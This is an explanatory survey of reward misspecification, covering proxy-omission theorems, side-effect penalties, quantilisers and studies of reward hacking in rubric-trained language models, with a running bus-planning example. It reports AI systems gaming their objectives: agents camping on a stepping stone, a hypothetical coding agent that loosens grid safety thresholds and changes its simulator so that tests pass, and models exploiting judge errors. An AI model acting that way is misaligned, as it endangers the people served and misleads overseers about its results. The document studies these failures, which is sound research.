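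Their main example shows how a small error in the learned reward can ruin the result. Suppose a system earns 0 in a waiting state, −1 on a stepping stone and 100 at the goal. It takes 100 steps on average to get from the waiting state to the stepping stone. From there, it can stay or move to the goal, which sends it back to the waiting state. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward gives the stepping stone 1 instead of −1. Staying there earns 1 per step, while a full round earns about 0.99 per step. The system therefore stays on the stepping stone forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

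Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2018 study of Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key, but agents trained on learned rewards climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that keeps helping a patient resist a compulsion for a minute at a time and never moves on to longer periods, because a cured patient would stop coming. In both cases, the system can't reach the goal often but can easily return to a stepping stone. The proof of severe harm covers only the three-state example, and real learned rewards are unlikely to fit its definitions exactly.

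A better model of how people choose could reduce the problem. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet, and another a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher total reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second. In their experiments, regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and led to behaviour that better fitted people's preferences. However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is harder in areas they know little about.

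The same confusion could affect the bus planner. Suppose the feature library includes the length of bus lanes, and Ana chooses plans with longer lanes because she expects them to make buses faster. A score fitted to her choices might reward lane length itself, and the planner could then add lanes to streets where they save no time. The developer can test for this by asking Ana to compare two plans with equal bus speeds but different lengths of bus lane. If she has no preference, she valued the lanes only as a means to faster buses. But if she doubts the stated speeds, she may still choose the longer lanes, expecting them to save time.

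## Why optimising an incomplete feature list can make people worse off

Even with the right weights, Ana's score leaves out the hospital stop. The harder a planner searches for plans with a high score, the more likely it is to find one that saves time by removing the stop, so a more capable planner can serve Ana worse.

Her score is a *proxy objective*, the measure a system optimises in place of what people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimising any proxy that omits a feature eventually does unlimited harm.

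### A model with limited resources

In their model, people care about L features of the world and always want more of each. The proxy includes fewer than L of these features and rises whenever any included feature increases. Each feature has a lowest possible value. Every state has a cost, which rises with every feature, and the system can reach only states whose cost is within a fixed budget. It keeps increasing the proxy until it is as close as possible to the highest value the budget allows.

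Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values can't total more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

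The table shows one route the system could take, starting from high diversity and well-being and assuming no feature can fall below zero.

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because revenue and engagement start low, where an extra point uses little of the budget. Utility peaks at 20, the most the budget allows, then falls while the proxy keeps rising. Between the last two rows, the proxy gains only 0.14, while diversity and well-being lose a point each. Designers who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement. Because the system gets no credit for diversity or well-being, it could also take a worse route and drop both immediately.

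### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 states that if the system settles in a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that an omitted feature is still above its minimum in the final state.
2. Lowering it slightly reduces the cost, so the system can afford more of a feature that the proxy includes.
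3. That raises the proxy, so the system had not finished.

For example, the website can't settle at (7, 7, 1, 1), because cutting diversity to 0 would let revenue rise from 7 to 7.07. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent must under-invest in any aspect of quality its evaluation omits.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the harm has no limit. It concerns the states that are within budget and have a utility of at least u:

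{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

Here C(s) is the cost of state s minus the budget. The theorem states that this set is compact for every u if and only if the following holds. For every u, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy based on fewer than L features, and every omitted feature, there is a level B such that if the omitted feature can fall below B, fully optimising the proxy brings utility down to u or lower.

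A compact set is closed and bounded, which here means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than u.

Suppose the system starts in the state with the highest proxy value among feasible states with a utility of at least u. It can raise the proxy further by lowering an omitted feature, as long as that feature can go low enough. The new state is also feasible, but its proxy value is higher than that of any feasible state with a utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u.

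Diminishing returns often produce this situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the set is compact if three things are true:

- Utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per feature.
- An extra unit of any feature always costs at least some fixed amount.
- The utility gained per unit of cost never rises as a feature grows, and tends to zero.

### How much depends on the assumptions

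Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines when maximising a proxy does harm, and finds compactness both too weak and too strong as a test. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee that anyone ends up worse off. In Neth's example, people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y. Utility is x + y, the budget requires 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the system maximises happiness alone. It starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. The set is compact, but the result depends on how far beauty can fall:

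| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

In the first row, people end up slightly better off than they started, because the system has no more beauty to trade away.

The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit. For example, if utility cannot fall below −10, every feasible state has a utility of at least −10. Without lower limits on the features, the set of these states is unbounded and therefore not compact. Yet people could still lose a great deal. Neth suggests considering the best feasible states instead. If each of them keeps some omitted feature above its minimum, then by Theorem 1 the system must settle on a worse state.

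The theorems also describe only where optimisation ends, not how long it takes to get there. Real systems usually stop earlier, though Neth notes that Gao and colleagues found similar curves when training against a simplified reward model.

### When an incomplete list does no harm

An incomplete list can be harmless for several reasons:

- *The omitted features don't compete with the listed ones.* A reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for the NeurIPS 2020 conference pointed out that the results rely heavily on the assumption that utility and cost strictly increase in every feature. If a bus planner cuts fuel costs by burning less fuel, it also reduces exhaust fumes, even if clean air isn't on its list.
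- *The omitted features have little left to lose.* If the website starts at (3, 3, 3, 3), worth 12, full optimisation raises utility to 14.1.
- *The listed features are always worth more than what they replace.* In another of Neth's examples, the budget requires x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each point of x that the system gives up buys a point of y, which is worth twice as much. With x as the proxy, the same budget would make every trade a bad one.
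- *The score is accurate for every option the system can choose.*

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a limit on how much true value is lost by choosing the option with the highest proxy value instead of the best option. The loss depends mainly on the proxy's largest overestimate of any option. Underestimates do little harm as long as the proxy doesn't badly underrate all the good options. If the proxy is always within 0.5 of the true value, the loss is at most 1.

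For example, suppose losing the hospital stop is worth −3 to Ana. Her score is accurate for P, Q and R, so using it to choose among them does her no harm. The planner then finds a plan that drops the stop and raises P's speed from 8 to 9. The new plan scores 7.0, but its true value is 4.0, which leaves Ana 2.4 worse off than she would have been with P, at 6.4.

An objective that is right about most options gives little protection against bad outcomes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls two railway switches, with four possible settings. Its objective matches people's values for three settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. A system that maximises this objective always chooses the fourth setting.

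The size of rare, extreme errors matters too. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results for when the gap between the proxy and the goal is random. Optimising the proxy remains useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

### A complete list with the wrong weights

Adding the missing features doesn't solve the problem if the weights are wrong. Suppose the website's designers include all four features but give revenue ten times the weight of each of the others. The system settles at about (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), with a utility of 12.8, which is lower than the 14.1 it reached with two features missing.

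Cross and colleagues prove a general result for bounded features. Suppose a state has a utility of η or less, and no feature can increase from there without another falling. Then optimising some proxy that rises with every feature people care about will drive utility down to η or below. For the website, (10, 0, 0, 0) is such a state, so optimising some such proxy leads to a utility of only 10. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant system that optimises for both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

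The result shows that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the most natural proxies to work well when they agree closely with people's values.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) examines how much an objective has to convey about people's preferences to be safe. It studies outcome-based objectives, which reward results regardless of how the system achieves them. With such an objective, a developer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The alternative is to judge actions directly, as when a developer trains a system to imitate people.

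One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its objective counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes, creating a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The developer could rule out either trick after noticing it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

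Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines:

- *An uninformed policy* acts without any information about the world or what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The best expected value that any such policy achieves is V0.
- *An uninformed objective* contains no information about what people want, but a highly capable system maximises it. The system might rearrange the whole world to do so. The best expected value this achieves is V̄, which they expect to be far below V0.

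A result is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold V† between the two. On a scale where the best outcome is worth at most 1, their theorem states that an objective can avoid catastrophe only if

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

where

D(a, b) = a·log2(a/b) + (1 − a)·log2((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The left side is how much information the objective contains about people's true preferences. Each outcome has some probability that a capable system could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these probabilities. The standard deviation σ̄ measures how much the true value varies when the system maximises the uninformed objective.

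The formula comes from imagining that we give the system a list of safe outcomes. Identifying each one takes information, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Many of the listed outcomes will be impossible. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the list needs about a million entries to include one that is possible.

Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4, so the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is manageable, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be astronomical. They suggest that one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes to describe, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

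When its conditions hold, the theorem applies to every objective that carries too little information, whereas Cross and colleagues show only that some bad objectives exist. But the conditions are very restrictive. The system must know its environment and maximise a fixed objective perfectly. What people want must be independent of what the system can achieve, and the values of different outcomes must be independent of each other, so that learning the value of one outcome tells us nothing about the values of the others.

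A feature-based score violates the last condition. If Ana likes a plan with a speed of 8, she will probably like the same plan with a speed of 9. Marklund and colleagues partly address this by grouping outcomes so that values are equal within each group and independent between groups. In this version, p is the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. For a large group, that chance could be close to 1, which would cut the requirement in the example from 4 billion bits to 4. They argue that p would stay tiny, but they assume that the system can reach either every outcome in a group or none.

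The theorem is therefore weak evidence against a score whose features reliably predict what people want. It is more worrying for systems that can produce outcomes unlike any that people have judged, because the familiar features may no longer predict what people want.

### Limiting how hard the system optimises

The website would do best if the system stopped at (5, 5, 5, 5). Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They limit the system's capability by penalising it for moving away from the best uninformed policies. For any limit on how much information the objective may carry, however tight, some objective within that limit does better than V0 at some level of optimisation. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

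This shows that a good combination exists, but it doesn't help a developer find one, and the improvement could be tiny. The proof also uses a special case, an objective made by shrinking the true one and adding random noise. Forgetting the hospital stop is a different kind of error, because it always favours plans that remove the stop.

Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to an earlier version or by stopping training early, but it is hard to know when to stop. When the website's utility peaks, its proxy is 10 and still rising. Even if the designers knew to set a target of 10, the system could also reach it at (5, 5, 0, 0), where utility is half its peak.

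Cross and colleagues suggest *quantilisers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser picks at random from a fixed share of the highest-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose a planner picks this way from the top 10% of 1,000 bus plans, and only the highest-scoring plan drops the hospital stop. The chance of losing the stop is 1%, whereas a maximiser would certainly remove it. But if half of the top 100 plans drop the stop, the chance is 50%. The planner is also less likely than a maximiser to choose an exceptionally good plan.

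### Updating the objective

Designers can also change the proxy as circumstances change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of cost when the feature increases slightly. On the website, a feature's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. At the start, sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.08 for diversity and well-being.

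They prove that if the proxy consists of the most sensitive features, any small enough gain in the proxy also raises utility, as long as the system doesn't waste resources. The website's original proxy was therefore a good choice at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop the system. If they overshoot, diversity and well-being become the most sensitive features, so the designers can switch the proxy to those two.

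Without the condition about waste, the system could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the designers could avoid the worst case only by switching the system off immediately.

If the system also holds all the other features constant, repeated updates lead to the best possible state. Each proxy contains only the most sensitive and least sensitive features, so the system trades one for the other. The website gets there in four rounds:

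| Features in the proxy | State afterwards | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and diversity | (5.48, 2, 5.48, 6) | 18.95 |
| Engagement and well-being | (5.48, 4.47, 5.48, 4.47) | 19.90 |
| Revenue and engagement | (5, 5, 5.48, 4.47) | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

A second NeurIPS reviewer objected that choosing these features requires knowing people's true utility, in which case the designers could use it as the objective. A weaker assumption seems more realistic, since designers may notice that well-being has fallen too far without knowing its exact value. But they still need some way to measure well-being, and they can't add a feature that nobody has thought of. The updates must also come before the system does too much damage, and the system must not prevent them.

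### Penalising side effects

Holding the omitted features constant helps even without updates, because any increase in the proxy then also increases utility. If diversity and well-being stay at 6, revenue and engagement can rise to 3.74 each, for a utility of 19.5. However, developers don't usually know everything they have omitted, and keeping things constant can also do harm. For example, the same reviewer pointed out that the system would have to keep cutting a growing tree back to its original height.

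Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, offer a way around both problems. They propose the objective

U = u − μR

where u is the task, R measures the system's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. To measure R, they suggest millions or even billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. People don't need to value these facts or define them precisely. The hope is that a system can't do anything drastic without disturbing some of them. The comparison is with a world in which nobody had switched the system on, so a tree that would have grown anyway can keep growing.

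Choosing the formula for R is difficult. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestions is to calculate how much switching on the system changes the probability of each exact combination of facts, and use the largest change. This can miss large effects. Suppose the facts are the results of 30 coin tosses, and the system makes the first coin always land heads. The probability of any exact sequence changes by only about one in a billion. Comparing the probabilities for each coin separately would reveal the effect on the first coin.

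Choosing μ is also risky. A developer could start with a very high value, so that the system does nothing, and reduce it gradually. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the system might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Even a small useful action could have large effects if people hear about it and change their policies on AI.

The developer could exempt the system's answer from the penalty, but the answer could then be dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein also describe how two systems could deflect an asteroid with a laser. Each calculates one of the two coordinates needed to aim the laser, assuming that the other system is off and the laser will therefore miss and have little impact. This works only if neither system can observe that the other is on.

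The system might also find a loophole that nobody anticipated, or change how it estimates its own impact. And many low-impact systems could together still change the world a great deal.

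## What happens when language models are trained on fixed lists of criteria

Developers train language models to score well on fixed lists of criteria. Several studies from 2026 measured how this affects the models' answers.

### How a list of criteria becomes a reward

In *rubric-based reinforcement learning*, each question comes with a *rubric*, a list of written criteria with a weight for each. A second language model, called the judge, reads an answer and decides which criteria it meets. The answer's reward is

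R = (w1·g1 + w2·g2 + ... + wn·gn) / (w1 + w2 + ... + wn)

where g1 is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets criterion 1, and 0 if not. This is the additive score with yes-or-no features, divided by the total weight so that it runs from 0 to 1. If a criterion describes something bad, the answer earns the points by avoiding it.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes systems that apply one set of principles to every question, write a separate rubric for each question, or revise their rubrics during training. Much of the recent evidence on fixed rubrics comes from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics, one per question.

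In one medical question, someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident asks about the cause. The question's rubric has 32 criteria, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the weights of four. The table applies those four to two invented answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the pain followed a car accident | 8 | Yes | No |
| Avoids giving a single certain diagnosis | 9 | Yes | Yes |
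| Lists specific urgent warning signs | 10 | No | Yes |
| Describes whiplash or neck strain as a common injury | 7 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | 24/34 = 0.71 | 19/34 = 0.56 |

Answer A gets the higher reward, although a user couldn't learn from it which symptoms are an emergency. The usual training method samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If these two answers were the only ones sampled, the average would be 0.63, and the model would learn to answer more like A.

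The judge could also make a mistake. If A includes "see a doctor if you are worried", the judge might count that as listing warning signs and give A a perfect 1. Even if the judge is right about every criterion, the rubric could leave something out. A would lose no points for adding the false and dangerous claim that internal bleeding always shows within an hour, because none of the four criteria covers factual accuracy.

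### When the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) measured judges' mistakes separately from gaps in the rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

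A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics to check the judges. On the original model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria the training judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it, and weighted each credit by its criterion's weight in the rubric. With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, showed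 about the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter model.

The share of wrong credits can rise even if the answers aren't getting worse, because a model that already meets the easy criteria has fewer real improvements left to make, so the judge's mistakes make up more of the new credits. The panel's scores are more informative. When the weak judge was used for training in medicine, the panel's scores rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. Training therefore helped at first by the rubric's standard, but a developer who saw only the weak judge's scores wouldn't have known when to stop.

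Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. The model writes answers when given the rubric, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores peaked.

Judges wrongly gave credit in three main ways. In 36% of the wrong credits, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer didn't state. In the remaining 29%, the answer made a related point instead of the required one. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same.

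*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested judges more directly by having GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers to remove everything that met a particular criterion. After the edits, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. In one case, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varied by region. The rubric required the answer to ask where the patient lived. The answer included only a statement that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit for asking.

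Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the judge score separately whether the answer satisfies the criterion, contains the required content and supports that content, and to use the lowest of the three scores. Together with other changes to the rubrics and the reward, this raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical question-answering test, by 6 to 20 percentage points over training with an ordinary judge.

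The clearest evidence that a judge's bias can cause harm comes from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, in which Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B on questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model's score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 with an ordinary judge, but fell to 36.1 when answers containing self-praise received a bonus of 0.5. Biases in real judges are probably subtler than this. Even with the bonuses, the model failed to exploit the bias in two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset tested.

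### When the judge is right but the rubric leaves something out

A better judge can't make up for criteria missing from a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained on medical prompts using the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

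| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The losses fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted features, although training stopped long before any of these qualities reached its minimum. The other three runs showed the same pattern. In medicine, overall quality fell more than twice as far with the weak judge as with the strong one, and in science it fell about five times as far.

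Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Another 8.6% was on criteria that reward it for being correct or for leaving something out. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention but not every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

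Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational because they didn't train a model on more balanced rubrics for comparison. When they tracked answers to the same prompts through training, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer and contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The trained model may therefore make more false claims mainly because its answers are longer.

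The researchers also repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where overall quality fell by only 0.24. They link the weaker effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the model never trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain why its answers fell less in quality.

### Whether judges without a rubric are fair

A sceptic could say that the second comparison only replaced one set of preferences with another. The judges without a rubric in effect had a short one, because their instructions told them to rate conciseness and to mark factual correctness by counting false claims. An answer three times as long with the same error rate would therefore get a lower mark for correctness.

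Language models also favour longer answers more than people do, according to research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). That bias would have helped the trained model, which makes its loss more convincing. However, *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that the bias depends on the model. In its tests, Llama preferred longer answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. In the May result, each of the three panel models preferred the original on 68% to 73% of prompts, so one model's preferences don't explain it.

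Whether rubric training appears to improve a model can depend on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares Qwen3-4B before and after rubric training, using two judges that worked without a rubric. In medicine, both judges usually preferred the untrained model. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of the pairs where it made a clear choice, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 90%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges differed on which quality mattered more.

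A better test uses criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. The medical model's score on these criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0 during training, while its score on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Length alone doesn't explain the fall. Halving the maximum length during training made the answers 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria was still only 27.1.

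A language model again graded this test, though it agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on the benchmark's measure). Neither study asked doctors or patients which model's answers they preferred. The harm also depends on the task. In a comparison across four fields using the same general criteria, rubric training lowered scores in medicine, science and dialogue but raised them by 16 points in writing.

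### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make rubrics harder to exploit by removing a random share of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only at the steps where that criterion is kept.

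In the car accident example, dropping the whiplash criterion puts B ahead of A, by 19/27 to 17/27. Dropping the criterion about warning signs instead gives A a perfect score. If each of the four criteria is equally likely to be dropped, A still scores higher on average. Dropout mostly adds noise to the reward, especially for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then checked the models' answers with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model on questions and rubrics from outside its training data.

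| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average late in training | Science: best score | Science: average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slows the later decline and changes the best score only slightly. A developer who stopped ordinary training at its best point would do better than one who used dropout and kept training, but finding that point requires a stronger judge or some other warning sign. Too much dropout also lowers scores; at 60%, the late average in medicine was 27.7, below the score without dropout.

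The medical gains may be partly luck. Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with 50% dropout, and it averaged 26.2 and 23.1 late in training, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The gains of 6 to 7 points in science are harder to attribute to luck, although each comes from a single run.

Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria cover the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together raised the late averages by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

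Dropout can't reward a quality missing from the list, because every subset of criteria comes from that list. It might protect such a quality indirectly, by reducing the reward for filling answers with standard headings and disclaimers. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that remedies applied during training don't fix defects in the rubric itself, and proposes repairing the rubric first.

### Requiring criteria to hold together

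*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts much of the blame on the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing something vital by earning easier points. Its alternative, *protocol-level rubrics*, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a *failure clause*, which cancels the group's points if the answer does something specific, such as delaying urgent care.

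Suppose a developer groups the warning signs with avoiding a certain diagnosis, and the accident with whiplash. B completes the first group and scores 19/34, or 0.56. A completes only the second and scores 15/34, or 0.44, so the better answer now scores higher. But this result depends on the grouping. If the developer paired the warning signs with the accident instead, B would complete neither group and score 0, while A would score 0.47.

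The researchers tested several ways of using the rubrics to train Qwen3-4B on medical questions. The trained models' scores are averages over three runs.

| Training reward | Physicians' criteria | HealthBench rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
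| One overall score from a judge that reads the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. This is stronger evidence about causes than the May study offers, because only the way of combining the criteria changed. In medicine, asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as protocol-level rubrics, so a developer may not need the more complicated method. In science, protocol-level rubrics recovered 7.5 points on a general test of appropriateness, while the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

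Points from different groups still add up, so the model can raise its score by adding material. After training with protocol-level rubrics, its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000.

Grouping doesn't add missing criteria, but failure clauses sometimes do. For example, when the researchers added an unnecessary high-risk medical test to some answers, this raised the weighted-sum reward by 0.3 points on a 100-point scale but lowered the protocol-level reward by 5.8. However, a language model writes the failure clauses in advance, so they cover only the problems it predicts.

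The researchers also tried adding a missing criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum, this raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. With protocol-level rubrics, it raised the score from 36.8 to 43.1. The omission therefore seems to have caused part of the loss, but the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. Even with both changes, the model remained 11 points below its score before training.

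The rubrics worked better when they were used to select training answers. Fine-tuning the model on existing answers, each the best of six by rubric score, raised its score on the physicians' criteria to 66.3. Choosing the best of six exploits a rubric's gaps much less than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning does, though the improvement may also reflect the quality of the existing answers.

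## Finding and adding missing features

In the rubric experiments, adding a missing criterion helped the medical model, but only because researchers had worked out what the model's answers lacked. Developers often don't know which feature is missing, and their first evidence of a gap may be that the score doesn't fit people's answers.

### How an omission shows up

Ella takes the bus to work and lives beside the route. The developer has estimated her weights from her earlier answers as 0.4 for speed, 0.2 for low cost and 0.4 for step-free access. The planner's top-scoring plan for her is a new one, N, with vector (6, 5, 8). N is faster and cheaper than Q (5, 4, 8) and has the same access, so it scores higher than Q under any additive score with positive weights. Ella rejects N and picks Q because of night-time noise, which isn't in the feature library. N sends diesel buses past her bedroom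 until two in the morning.

One such answer could be a mistake. N scores 6.6 and Q scores 6.0, so the Bradley–Terry model gives Ella a 35% chance of picking Q by mistake. The chance of five such mistakes in a row is only about 0.6%. However, a program that only fits weights can make her answers less surprising by shrinking all the weights towards zero, until it gives every option a 50% chance and treats a clear preference as noise.

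A feature isn't necessarily missing when no weights fit someone's answers. No additive score could fit Ben's preferences either, but only because his trade-off between speed and cost depended on access, which was already in the library. A better test is to compare two plans that must tie under every score, such as N and N without the night diesels. If Ella consistently prefers one, a feature is missing, or a measurement is too coarse or wrong. If she were indifferent and answered at random, she would have only about a 2% chance of picking the same plan at least nine times out of ten.

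### Checking whether any objective fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a warning of this kind into a robot arm. Earlier methods looked for the weights that best explained what a person did, without considering that no weights might explain it. The new method assumes that the probability of a movement is proportional to

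e^(−β × cost)

where the cost is a weighted sum of features and β measures how well the movement fits those weights. At β = 0, the person might as well be moving at random. The robot estimates β and the weights together, keeping the overall size of the weights fixed, because doubling them and halving β would give the same predictions. If β is low for every possible set of weights, the person probably cares about something outside the library.

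Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's library had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people avoided the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a feature missing from the library, the robot had low confidence in all weights.

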